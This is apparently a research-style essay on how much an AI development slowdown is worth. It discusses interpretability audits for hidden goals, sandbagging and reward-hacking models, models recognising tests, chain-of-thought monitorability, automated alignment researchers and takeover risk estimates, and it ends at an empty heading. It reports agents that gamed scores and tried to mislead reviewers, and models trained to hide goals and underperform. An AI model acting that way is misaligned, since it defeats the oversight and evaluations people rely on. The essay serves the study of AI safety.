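The critique *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its evaluation methods justify. Many of the AI evaluators belong to the same family as the model they assess, so they may agree because they share the same assumptions. Their agreement would then provide less independent evidence than it seems to.

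OpenAI uses internal evidence differently, in the small detectors that decide which cases its monitoring system examines more closely.

### Planted goals and natural ones

Nobody knows whether planted goals are easier or harder to find than goals a model acquires by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues mention that planted goals may be easier to find because training a model briefly on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its activations in a way researchers can often read. A goal that forms gradually over long training might be spread much more widely.

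How the behaviours are planted also matters a lot. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51 percent of the time on the easiest group of AuditBench models and 22 percent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Real models probably acquire most of their bad behaviours by being rewarded for them, which seems closer to learning from examples than from a written description. If so, the lower figure is more relevant.

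Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that decided for itself to hide its abilities might be easier to catch than their models, which they trained directly to underperform. Their models had no need to reason about underperforming, so they left nothing suspicious in their chains of thought. A model that chose to sandbag might have to work out a plan in writing. But it might also notice the auditors' methods and adapt to them, which a password-locked model can't do.

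One reader of Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested in a reply that laboratory tests underrate internal tools. Companies put far more effort into making their products sound friendly than researchers put into their test models. An auditor may therefore learn less by asking a product about its goals than by asking a test model, while the product's activations could remain a more reliable guide than its answers. AuditBench allows a weak test of this idea, since some of its models were trained more strongly than others not to confess. The internal tools did worse on the more strongly trained models, contrary to what the argument predicts, though this training was tiny by a company's standards.

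The most natural example so far is a reward-hacking model that Gurnee and colleagues took from earlier research. It was trained on invented documents about ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic uses for real models. It learned to cheat on many tasks and began to misbehave in other ways it had not been trained to. When a user asked it for a program to check credit card numbers, the J-lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its reply. For a clean version, the J-lens showed only ordinary words.

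This is encouraging, but much of the signal was present once the model had read the documents, before any reinforcement learning, so the words might partly reflect what the model had read about rather than what it intended to do. Later safety training weakened the signal but left some of the misbehaviour on coding tasks, so an auditor who saw the weaker signal might have concluded that the model was safer than it was.

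### Amodei's target and Nanda's doubts

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was also willing to bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. The second standard is much higher. An audit that detected 51 percent of problems would meet the first standard, taken literally, but that rate would be far too low for the regulator in the earlier example.

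Amodei thought at the time that extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. If interpretability needed at least five years, it would not be ready before 2030, and a lead of one or two years would be too short. His argument for using a lead to work on interpretability works best if researchers are already close to a usable audit, or if the systems arrive later than he feared.

He had some reason for optimism, because researchers had recently learned to trace some of the steps in a model's reasoning and had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so they had found perhaps 3 percent of the concepts. Nobody knows how the number of known features relates to the detection rate. The missing 97 percent might be mostly unimportant or might include the concepts an auditor needs most.

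Amodei opposed requiring such audits by law at that stage because it wasn't clear what the law should require of companies. He preferred a rule that companies disclose how they use interpretability in testing. Such a rule can be useful while audits are still immature, since companies can learn from each other's methods before anyone relies on the results.

Nanda doubts that audits will become highly reliable, though he isn't certain. Existing tools make errors and miss things, and researchers can't check their results against a known account of what a model is really thinking. He also expects models to contain many messy, half-learned rules alongside the parts that people can understand. He suspects that important abilities such as deception are among the understandable parts, but he can't be sure.

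Nanda's most important argument is that finding signs of deception can show that a model is misaligned, but failing to find them proves little unless the auditors know they have looked everywhere. He wonders whether understanding 90 percent of a model would be enough, or 99.99 percent. One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever was hiding in the rest. Another replied that the best explanations so far account for perhaps 20 to 50 percent of the small parts of a model that they describe.

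If Nanda is right, today's audits are much better at flagging problems in a model than at ruling them out. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Google DeepMind's turn to more practical work follows naturally from this view, because a team that doesn't expect to understand models completely has good reason to look for partial tools that help now.

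Amodei and Nanda disagree mainly about whether researchers can reach a much higher standard in the time available. Nanda thinks human researchers would probably use an extra year or two to make a set of imperfect safeguards somewhat better, with no large jump at the end. Someone can therefore believe that a very reliable audit would transform the situation and still expect fairly steady returns to extra time, because they don't expect anyone to build one.

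The experiments published so far fit Nanda's account better. Interpretability tools have helped with some models and failed with others, and simpler methods have often done better. But AuditBench used a small investigator and tools for an open model, and a leading company may be able to do much better on its own systems. The J-lens, which came out later, found signals that an older tool had missed.

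### A moving threshold

An audit that works on today's models may fail on the next ones. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and several kinds of evidence suggest that the standard interpretability must meet is rising.

Newer models often recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model says it is being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 also commonly recognised tests but didn't always say so. When a model doesn't say so, auditors depend more on evidence from inside the model.

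The chain of thought may also become less useful. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become harder to monitor. A researcher who replied to Nanda's post thinks the most dangerous future models may reason in forms that people can't read. For this reason, much of the research on controlling untrusted models already assumes that nobody can monitor the chain of thought.

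Losing one safeguard raises the standard that the others have to meet. Suppose the regulator in the earlier example also has two other checks that fail independently, each catching 60 percent of misaligned models with the same false-alarm rate as the internal audit. The audit then needs a detection rate of only 44 percent, but this rises to 75 percent if one of the other checks stops working and 89 percent if both do.

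More capable AI also helps the auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better investigators may need less help to use their tools well. Many mistakes in their study were failures to ask the right question or follow up a clue, which a stronger model might avoid. But better investigators can't help much if the tools give them no useful clues about the models that hide best.

A slowdown in AI development gives audit research more time to improve between model generations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit catches 60 percent of misaligned models, each month of research adds three percentage points, and each new generation of models subtracts ten. If a new generation arrives every three months, the audit gains nine points and then loses ten, so it never reaches 89 percent. If the interval doubles to six months, the audit gains 18 points before each loss of ten and reaches 89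 percent in the seventeenth month. With a complete pause, it reaches 89 percent in the tenth month.

In this example, a slowdown has no lasting benefit unless it leaves more than about three and a third months between generations, because only then does the audit improve from one generation to the next. The regulator also can't relax the slowdown after the audit first reaches 89 percent. With six months between generations, the next model would bring the rate down to 84 percent, and researchers would need almost two more months to make the audit reliable again. Returns to extra time could therefore have a threshold even if research progressed at a steady rate.

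The real size of the loss with each generation is unknown. It depends on how much of what researchers learn about one model carries over to the next.

### What a convincing result would look like

Nobody can yet say whether audits have been improving smoothly or in jumps, because the published tests used different models, tools and definitions of success. Researchers could find out by repeating one test every few months, running old tools on new models and new tools on old ones. If the new tools did much better on old models but no better on new ones, auditors would be making progress without getting closer to the threshold.

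To show that an audit had passed the threshold, researchers would have to run a blind test on both misaligned and aligned models. Some of the aligned models should have strange habits, and some of the misaligned ones should have acquired their goals in ordinary training, not had them planted. The auditors would have to state beforehand which results would make them approve or reject a model. Otherwise they could explain away a correct signal, as the auditors of Cedar did.

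To be 95 percent confident that audits detect at least 89 percent of misaligned models, auditors would have to catch 26 such models in a row. They would also have to pass 29 sound models in a row to show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 10 percent. A company could probably arrange a test of this size, since AuditBench already contains 56 models. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models across their two games, so they did not estimate a detection rate.

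This kind of test could not show that an audit meets a much higher standard. If a regulator required a detection rate of 99.9 percent, auditors would have to catch 2,995 different misaligned models without a miss. They would instead have to support such a claim by explaining why the audit works.

Even 26 successes would be evidence only about models similar to those tested. A regulator would have more reason to trust the audit if it also worked on the next generation of models before researchers had adjusted the audit. The strongest evidence from actual use would be a case in which a company held back a model because of evidence from inside it, even though the model had passed every behavioural test, and later investigation proved the company right.

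## How AI researchers and the timing of a slowdown change the value of a month

AI models may soon do much of alignment research. A month when AI is close to human level could then produce as much research as half a year does now, so the value of a slowdown would depend on when it happens as well as how long it lasts.

Faster research delivers the same returns in less time without changing the shape of the curve. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual rate cuts all later danger by 8.3 percent. If AI makes research five times as fast and the baseline risk is 75 percent, three months of research lower the risk to 32 percent, compared with 66 percent at the usual rate, ignoring the danger of waiting. Those three months provide 58 percent of the first year's benefit instead of 26 percent, because they leave much less risk for the other nine months to reduce.

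If the baseline risk is 99 percent, the first three months remove about 4, 9 and 14 percentage points respectively. Returns still rise at first, but they start to diminish after three and a half months instead of a year and a half. A technique that needs 18 months of work at the usual rate would mature in less than four months.

AI researchers could therefore make diminishing returns flatten out sooner and threshold-shaped returns jump sooner. How much sooner depends on which kinds of research AI researchers can do well.

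### Ten failures with known tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that correct ten known failures in small open models. Four of the failures involve false or overconfident answers: agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), stating something the model knows is false, making claims that a source doesn't support, and hiding uncertainty. Another four are obeying a harmful request disguised by a jailbreak, following instructions hidden in a document, exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, and taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage. The other two are social bias and revealing private information.

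For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and tried again. The agents could read each other's results. The rules forbade them to use the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and another copy of Claude checked their code before each run.

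Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 percent. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

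The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced nearly all the failures in longer simulated conversations. The agents needed several benchmarks to find methods that generalised, since those they developed using only one did not.

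For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper about at least one of the failures. They proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point didn't improve their results.

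The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, which partly rewards luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, but the human figure is an average of six proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

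Chen and colleagues suggest a division of work rather than a direct contest between people and agents. People could choose or build the benchmarks, agents could search for promising methods, and people could then refine those methods. Agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150.

The agents mostly improved methods that people had already published. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their attempts used the same basic technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. If agents can use up most of the available improvements of this kind within days, a developer that cares enough to run them hardly needs a slowdown for this work. That would weaken the case for the first months of a slowdown, because some of the quick fixes that seem to make those months valuable would already be finished.

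### Research without a score

The experiment shows that AI can speed up work on failures people already know how to measure. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but Chen and colleagues later narrowed the title to "well-characterized" failures.

In a test closer to what a leading company would need, they also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct the ten failures in a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The best set had only about 2,400 examples.

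That is impressively fast, but Sonnet 5 was optimising the same kind of simulated audit that the researchers used to compare the models. The audit covers only ten failures, and a company has to worry about many others. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which seems to have caused much of the misbehaviour of 2026.

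Earlier studies also found that agents do well when researchers can measure success. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the more open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers. That result is the best sign so far that agents can help with more than routine repairs. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) relates this problem to scalable oversight, the problem of aligning AI that is smarter than people. But such experiments usually use questions whose answers the researchers know, so they can measure success here too. People supervising an AI much smarter than themselves wouldn't have the answers.

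UK AISI, the government institute that ran the sandbagging games, argues that AI-generated research on hard-to-supervise problems will contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Agents learn to produce work that reviewers accept, so their remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at catching. They may also make mistakes that no human would, or use arguments that people can't evaluate. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may all make the same mistakes, and a hundred studies that agree could be little stronger as evidence than one.

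Extra months of such research could increase the risk of catastrophe by making a developer confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues chose failures that have benchmarks partly to avoid this problem.

Some agents cheated even with benchmarks. A monitor that read the records of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39 of them. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of the test or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues say that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor and the agents were also both Opus 4.8, so the monitor might have missed anything that model tends to overlook.

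I would be surprised if AI researchers helped only with failures that have a benchmark, since they can write code and run experiments for almost any project.

### What AI cannot hurry

AI can most easily shorten the parts of research spent writing code, searching for ideas and running small experiments. In the study, five agents made about 150 attempts within two days, or roughly 30 each, one after another. If each training run had taken a week instead of half an hour, the same 30 rounds would have taken about seven months, and an infinitely fast agent would have saved little more than a day.

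A developer could run more experiments at the same time, but then later ones couldn't build on earlier ones, which seems to matter. When the researchers stopped agents working on sycophancy from reading each other's results, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 23 to 17 percent, although this was a single run.

Chen and colleagues expect the most serious failures to be slower to study, because some may appear only when a model works on its own for days. They worry that alignment research may therefore speed up less than capability research, which gets feedback more easily. As one remedy, they suggest training models to predict which experiments will work, or which quick measurements can stand in for slow ones. If that succeeded, AI could shorten some of the work that now depends on long runs.

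Suppose a technique needs 18 months of work at the usual rate, and AI speeds up everything except a few fixed steps. The next table shows how long it would take.

| Months that AI cannot shorten | Total if AI makes the rest 4 times as fast | Total if AI makes the rest 20 times as fast |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.5 months | 0.9 months |
| 3 | 6.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 | 9.0 months | 6.6 months |
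| 9 | 11.3 months | 9.5 months |

If nine months of the work can't be shortened, even very fast AI researchers can't finish within a six-month lead. Soares's argument about serial research time still applies to whatever part AI can't shorten. He thought serial research time was mainly spent slowly developing better concepts. AI might speed that up a great deal, but a training run takes as long as the hardware requires.

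Human checking is another slow step. If a person needed two hours to check each of the 1,601 methods, checking them all would take more than a year and a half. The researchers didn't need to, because they used the scores to choose a few methods to examine. On a problem without a score, people would have to judge far more of the methods or trust other AIs to judge them.

Trust in AI researchers could create another threshold. A developer that suspects its AI researchers of secretly pursuing other goals can't safely rely on their work on oversight or on training the next model, however quickly they produce it. Once it has good reason to trust them, it can suddenly use all of that work. The months before that point might seem to achieve little, even though they made the later speed possible.

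### Early or late in the takeoff

The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when smarter AIs can help. One rule it proposes would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Compared with a fixed limit on computing power for capability research, this rule slows progress less at first and more later. It also delays when AIs become able to sabotage research or align the next model to themselves.

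The same rule could keep the best AI researchers away from alignment work. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, but it recognises that exemptions could make the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

It also gives several reasons to start earlier. A government that plans to wait for the Automated Coder milestone might change its mind, or might recognise the milestone only after AI has passed more dangerous ones. Early practice would also make later rules easier to introduce and run. The group's members are confident that aggressive slowing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, but they disagree about whether it should begin today.

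Gan asks when a company should take the one-year pause described earlier, in which it moves its computing power from capability research to safety research. His "early" pause starts at the Automated Coder, so he and the AI Futures Project largely agree about that starting point. They differ about what to do during the following 18 months.

In his main scenario, the best time for this pause is right at the start. If the company waits, it goes through some dangerous steps without the knowledge the pause would have given it, and then spends the pause with a more dangerous model. By month 16.7, an extra month of even this intensive research does more harm than good.

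Waiting can still be better if research becomes more productive as AI improves, or if knowledge about early models doesn't fully apply to later ones. Gan tests both possibilities, separately and together.

| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, best start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
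| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

A tripling of research productivity doesn't favour waiting by itself, because Gan ties productivity to capability, and most of the capability gain comes in the last few months. By month 9.2, AI has covered only about 18 percent of the distance to top-expert-dominating AI, so research is about 22 percent more productive than at the start. By the time research is much more productive, the models are already dangerous and little of the transition remains to protect.

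If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless, the two effects combine, and a pause at month 9.2 leaves about 39 percent more useful knowledge at the end than an immediate pause. Only about 6 percent of the danger in the main scenario comes before that month, so the company gives up little protection by waiting.

Gan assumes that capability research becomes ten times as fast for the same computing power, while safety research becomes at most three times as productive. The case for a later pause would be stronger if AI sped up both equally. Chen and colleagues' concern about slow feedback suggests that safety research will speed up less, but no one has measured how much less.

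If the transition takes 36 months instead of 18, the best start moves to month 26.1 when both conditions hold, and waiting until then lowers risk by 50 points, compared with 43.8 without waiting. When only the loss of knowledge applies, the best start moves to month 21.3, but waiting gains only about one point.

The rule about older models does less well in Gan's model. He adjusts each policy to use a year of lead. For this rule, that means using models 21 months old instead of nine in his main scenario. The rule lowers the risk by 6.8 points, while guaranteeing customers and safety research minimum shares of computing power lowers it by 58.6. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the second policy also puts five times as much of the computing power into safety research. The older-model rule does better if danger continues after the transition, because there is then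 more risk left for late research to reduce.

### Bostrom's short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when launching superintelligence would be best for people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes a successful superintelligence could extend the average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. In his simplest calculation, launching immediately is better for people alive today than never launching if the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years.

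People can wait for AI to become safer, but about 2.5 percent of them die each year. If the risk from AI is 20 percent, another year of waiting is worthwhile on these assumptions only if it lowers that risk by at least about two percentage points. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait another year for a much smaller reduction.

Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary. In Phase 1, before human-level AI exists, researchers make moderate progress by studying weaker systems. Phase 2 begins when developers could deploy the human-level system but choose to wait. He expects very fast progress for the first few weeks or months of this phase, which he calls a "safety windfall", because researchers can now study the system itself and use it to help them. He expects fast progress for perhaps another year, then about the Phase 1 rate for several years, and very slow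 progress after that.

For many combinations of initial risk and progress, he finds that the best pause in Phase 2 lasts from a few months to a few years. In some cases, he would speed up Phase 1 to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. The AI Futures Project also wants the extra time to come when AI is more capable, but it doesn't share his conclusion that getting there sooner may be good.

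Bostrom's model combines a late pause with diminishing returns, but he assumes this pattern rather than measuring it. If a reliable audit took two years of work on the new system, the large safety gain would come at the end of the pause instead of the beginning, and a pause of a few months would miss it.

In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had also planned to examine which timing would minimise existential risk, but left that for later work, which he might never do. His preferred waiting times therefore can't determine how long a slowdown should last for someone who gives great weight to future generations.

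### Spending a limited lead

A developer that expects steady or diminishing returns, and thinks its knowledge will carry over to later models, has good reason to use its lead at the start of the takeoff. Waiting when those expectations are correct is a worse mistake than pausing too early when they are wrong. By Gan's formulas, a pause at month 9.2 would lower the risk by about 51 points in his main scenario, nine fewer than an immediate pause. In the scenario that favours waiting, an immediate pause would give up only three points of risk reduction.

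A developer choosing between those two dates would therefore have to think the second case was about three times as likely as the first before waiting made sense. It would also have to be confident that it could still pause later, because even if it knew that waiting was better, a 7 percent chance of losing the option to pause would cancel the benefit.

A threshold can reverse this advice. Suppose a developer has an eight-month lead and needs a technique that takes 18 months of work, including three that AI can't shorten. If it pauses before AI speeds up the research, its lead runs out ten months before the technique is ready. If it waits until AI makes the rest of the work four times as fast, it finishes in 6.8 months. But if AI can't shorten six of the 18 months, the work takes nine months even with the speedup, and the developer runs out of time whether it pauses early or late. It should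 then start the slow steps before the pause, if they don't require the later model.

If returns follow Bostrom's model, the developer should save its lead for the real system, pause as soon as that system exists, and expect most of the benefit quickly. It doesn't need to decide the length of the pause beforehand. In another version of the model, the developer tests the system each time research has reduced its risk by a fifth, and launches sooner if the system keeps passing. A system with an 80 percent risk passes a test only 20 percent of the time, while one with a 5 percent risk passes 95 percent of the time, so a few tests are usually enough to distinguish them. Tests are much worse at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

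If a dangerous model could pass such tests by hiding its goals, the developer might end the pause too early.

This is a reason to spend at least some of the lead before AI does most of the research. In Gan's model, research becomes more productive as AI becomes more capable, but not as developers get better at checking whether they can trust it. If an early month of work on audits or monitoring allowed a developer to use AI researchers safely six months later, the value of that month would include part of the value of everything those AI researchers later achieved.

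## Why estimates for short and long slowdowns differ so much

There is no scientific way to calculate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026), so every estimate of a slowdown's value rests on personal judgement. Most of the published numbers come from people who worked on *AI 2040*. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's estimates for each plan the scenario compares. Kokotajlo's figure for the ten-year plan appears in the summary of his 80,000 Hours interview. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), who also co-wrote the scenario, had already estimated the risk under a similar set of plans. The table also includes the example Gan used to fit his model.

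| Source | Date | Conditions | Outcome | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Full speed, then strict regulation that keeps the US ahead of China | Irreversible AI takeover | 75% → about 40% |
| Lifland, in Hamamoto | July 2026 | A race, then a verified international slowdown | Misaligned AI takeover | 75% → 28% |
| Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours | July 2026 | A verified international slowdown of about ten years | Total catastrophe | about 15% |
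| Greenblatt | 2025 | Almost no safety effort, then a ten-year international slowdown | AI takeover | 75% → 7% |

If the regulation in the August example adds twelve months, about as long as the American lead would last, it removes 35 percentage points of risk, or 2.9 a month. If the risk after ten years is Kokotajlo's 15 percent, the other nine years remove a further 25 points, or about 0.2 a month. An average month in the first year then removes more than twelve times as much risk as an average month after it. These steeply diminishing returns are surprising from a group whose director insists that three months can't solve alignment.

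The two figures come from different documents and measure different outcomes. An AI takeover could leave people alive, so total catastrophe may be the rarer event. *AI 2040* puts the risk of misaligned takeover under the ten-year plan at 19 to 30 percent, which would make the later months look even less valuable, at 0.1 to 0.2 points each.

The twelve months are also uncertain. The AI Futures Project calculates that, with three leading companies, a combined risk of 40 percent means each company runs a risk of roughly 1 percent a month. At that rate, the combined risk reaches 40 percent in about 17 months, close to the 18 months the group assumes for a transition at full speed. If the transition took a year longer, the combined risk would reach about 60 percent. The group may have rounded its numbers, or it may have expected much of the improvement to come from safer methods rather than extra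 time.

### Lifland's five plans

Lifland's estimates are easier to compare because one person made them all, for the same outcome. They assume that the United States starts attempting each plan in early 2029. In the next table, takeoff is the period from the Automated Coder to AI capable of taking over.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
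| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75% | 10% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% | 20% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% | 25% |
| B: sabotage Chinese AI projects to extend the lead | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% |
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 42% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than the others listed here.

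The returns in this table also diminish steeply at first. Plan C adds about a month to the takeoff and removes 15 points of risk. Plan C+ adds another five months and removes five more points, or one point a month. Going from Plan B to Plan A removes 22 points over three or four years, about half a point a month.

Most of the benefit still comes after the first six months. The risk falls by 20 points in that period and by another 27 over the following four and a half years. The first month is the most valuable, but Plan A reduces the risk the most. Some of the disagreement between supporters of short and long slowdowns may come from whether they focus on the value of each month or on making the risk as low as possible.

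One extra month of research is unlikely to remove 15 points by itself. Plan D requires companies to spend only 1 percent of their resources on safety, whereas Plan C has the leading company give up part of its lead for safety. Much of the gain probably comes from the leading company being more careful.

### Lowering the risk without solving the problem

Kokotajlo can consistently believe that the first months of a slowdown are the most valuable and that three months are nowhere near enough to solve alignment. If a three-month slowdown lowered the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, it would be one of the most valuable things any government had ever done, but alignment would still be unsolved.

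Kokotajlo describes the problem as making a mind that is smarter than people and shares their values. Plan A's first principle is to slow down whenever high confidence in safety requires it, and a 40 percent risk is very far from high confidence. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about its proposed limit of 1 percent a month for each company. The US aviation regulator allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

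The average of 0.2 points a month could also hide a threshold late in the decade. Kokotajlo thinks ten years would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. He finds success plausible if developers first obtain honest, cooperative, human-level AI researchers, then run a billion of them at 100 times human speed for a few years. In *AI 2040*, the world stops increasing AI capabilities in 2035, alignment becomes a science in 2038, and people begin to trust AIs in 2039. If this happened, the risk might fall quickly in the first year, slowly for several years, and quickly again near the end.

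### How fast the returns would have to diminish

A steady rate of research progress can't explain these estimates. If each month of research removed a twelfth of the remaining danger, as in Gan's main scenario, a ten-year pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk from 75 percent to about 2 percent, much lower than the estimates for Plan A. Nearly all of that 2 percent would come from the danger of waiting.

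The calculated risk is closer to Kokotajlo's figure if research slows down quickly. If knowledge again grows logarithmically, only one month of earlier work counts, and the first year lowers the risk from 75 percent to 39 percent, the risk after ten years is about 18 percent.

Steady research could also leave a risk of that size if the treaty had a 15 percent chance of collapsing into a race that almost always ends in disaster. The AI Futures Project expects even a well-run Plan A to carry significant existential risk, but two or three estimates are too few to determine how much of that risk comes from weak research and how much from weak politics.

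The views of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, fit diminishing returns better than any others discussed here. He thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, and he expects large early gains from the easiest alignment research. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause that solves the problem for good. He would rather have restraint at every new level of capability, with clear standards that a developer can meet before going on.

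### The risk of a race

A long slowdown can remove more risk when the risk at full speed is higher, and the *AI 2040* authors disagree widely about that risk. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo puts the risk of misaligned takeover at 90 percent under Plan D and roughly 70 percent under Plan C, in which the leading company slows down for a few months. Greenblatt's figures are 45 and about 20 percent. Kokotajlo therefore expects the short slowdown to reduce the risk by about 20 percentage points, and Greenblatt by about 25.

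Kokotajlo and Greenblatt give surprisingly close estimates of how much the short slowdown helps. It multiplies the odds of success by 3.9 on Kokotajlo's figures and by 3.3 on Greenblatt's. This could be a coincidence, because the estimates for the two plans rest on somewhat different assumptions.

The estimates differ much more in how much risk remains afterwards. Going from Plan C to Plan A removes at least 40 percentage points of risk for Kokotajlo, even if he accepts the scenario authors' highest estimate for Plan A. For Greenblatt, it removes about 13 points if the risk under Plan A is the 7 percent he gave in 2025, and almost none if it is the scenario authors' 2026 estimate of 19 to 30 percent. Baseline risk therefore explains this disagreement better than the shape of returns does. It doesn't settle which plan each prefers, since Greenblatt also thinks Plan A is worth pursuing.

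Any slowdown looks pointless if the baseline risk of AI takeover is very low. In a comment from thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he finds *AI 2040* very implausible and doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. If he is right, AI may pose little risk of taking over, which would leave little risk for even excellent research to remove. He doesn't give a probability there or say how productive alignment research would be. thezvi, who expects superintelligence soon, agrees that people who don't expect it should oppose anything like Plan A.

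### Slowing down alone or together

Short and long slowdowns usually happen under different political arrangements. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide years, possibly decades, of extra time, while American regulation alone could provide about a year at most. An estimate for a three-month slowdown is therefore usually about one company or country, while one for a ten-year slowdown is about a world in which rivals cooperate.

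An example from Carlsmith shows how much the effect of slowing down depends on what a rival does. Suppose a country believes the risk of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Slowing down raises the risk from 50 to 60 percent if the rival keeps racing and overtakes it, but lowers the risk to 10 percent if the rival slows down too.

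The example also makes cooperation look more feasible than many people assume. Each side may prefer to go slowly if it expects the other to do the same, because winning the race would still leave it with a 50 percent chance of extinction. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith warns that because expectations matter here, assuming the rival will race can make a race more likely.

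The plans also differ in how many people work on safety. Lifland's comparison gives Plan D 200 researcher-years of safety work and Plan A a million. If companies kept Plan D's staffing for a six-year takeoff, they would get 1,200 researcher-years. Nearly all the additional work under Plan A therefore comes from having more researchers rather than more time. Plan A also has 200,000 times as much computing power for safety.

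Even with all these resources, the odds of success in Lifland's estimates rise less than eightfold, from 1:3 to about 2.6:1. If nothing else had changed, each doubling of researcher-years would account for an increase of about 18 percent in the odds. But Plan A also makes nearly all AI research public, so rival companies and outside auditors can check how a developer trains its models, and it removes much of the pressure to ignore a warning. Lifland's table doesn't separate the value of five extra years from the value of these changes, which makes the political arrangement the best explanation of the gap between his short and long plans.

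The fear that the deal will collapse also helps explain why the scenario lasts about ten years and not 50, although the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia survived for decades before expiring. The Astral Codex Ten essay adds that a country that had hidden 1.5 percent of its AI chips might need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from them, so the agreement should achieve its purpose before then. Later, better chips and algorithms might let someone train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's equipment, and inspectors could no longer find every project. None of these reasons implies that research stops being useful after ten years.

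Amodei's reasons for asking for an extra year or two are less clear. He may think that is as much time as developers could realistically get. He may also believe that a usable "AI MRI" is close, or that the first year of research would bring the largest gains. He doesn't claim that a third year would be worth much less than the second, so his request isn't evidence that he expects diminishing returns.

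### What else a decade could buy

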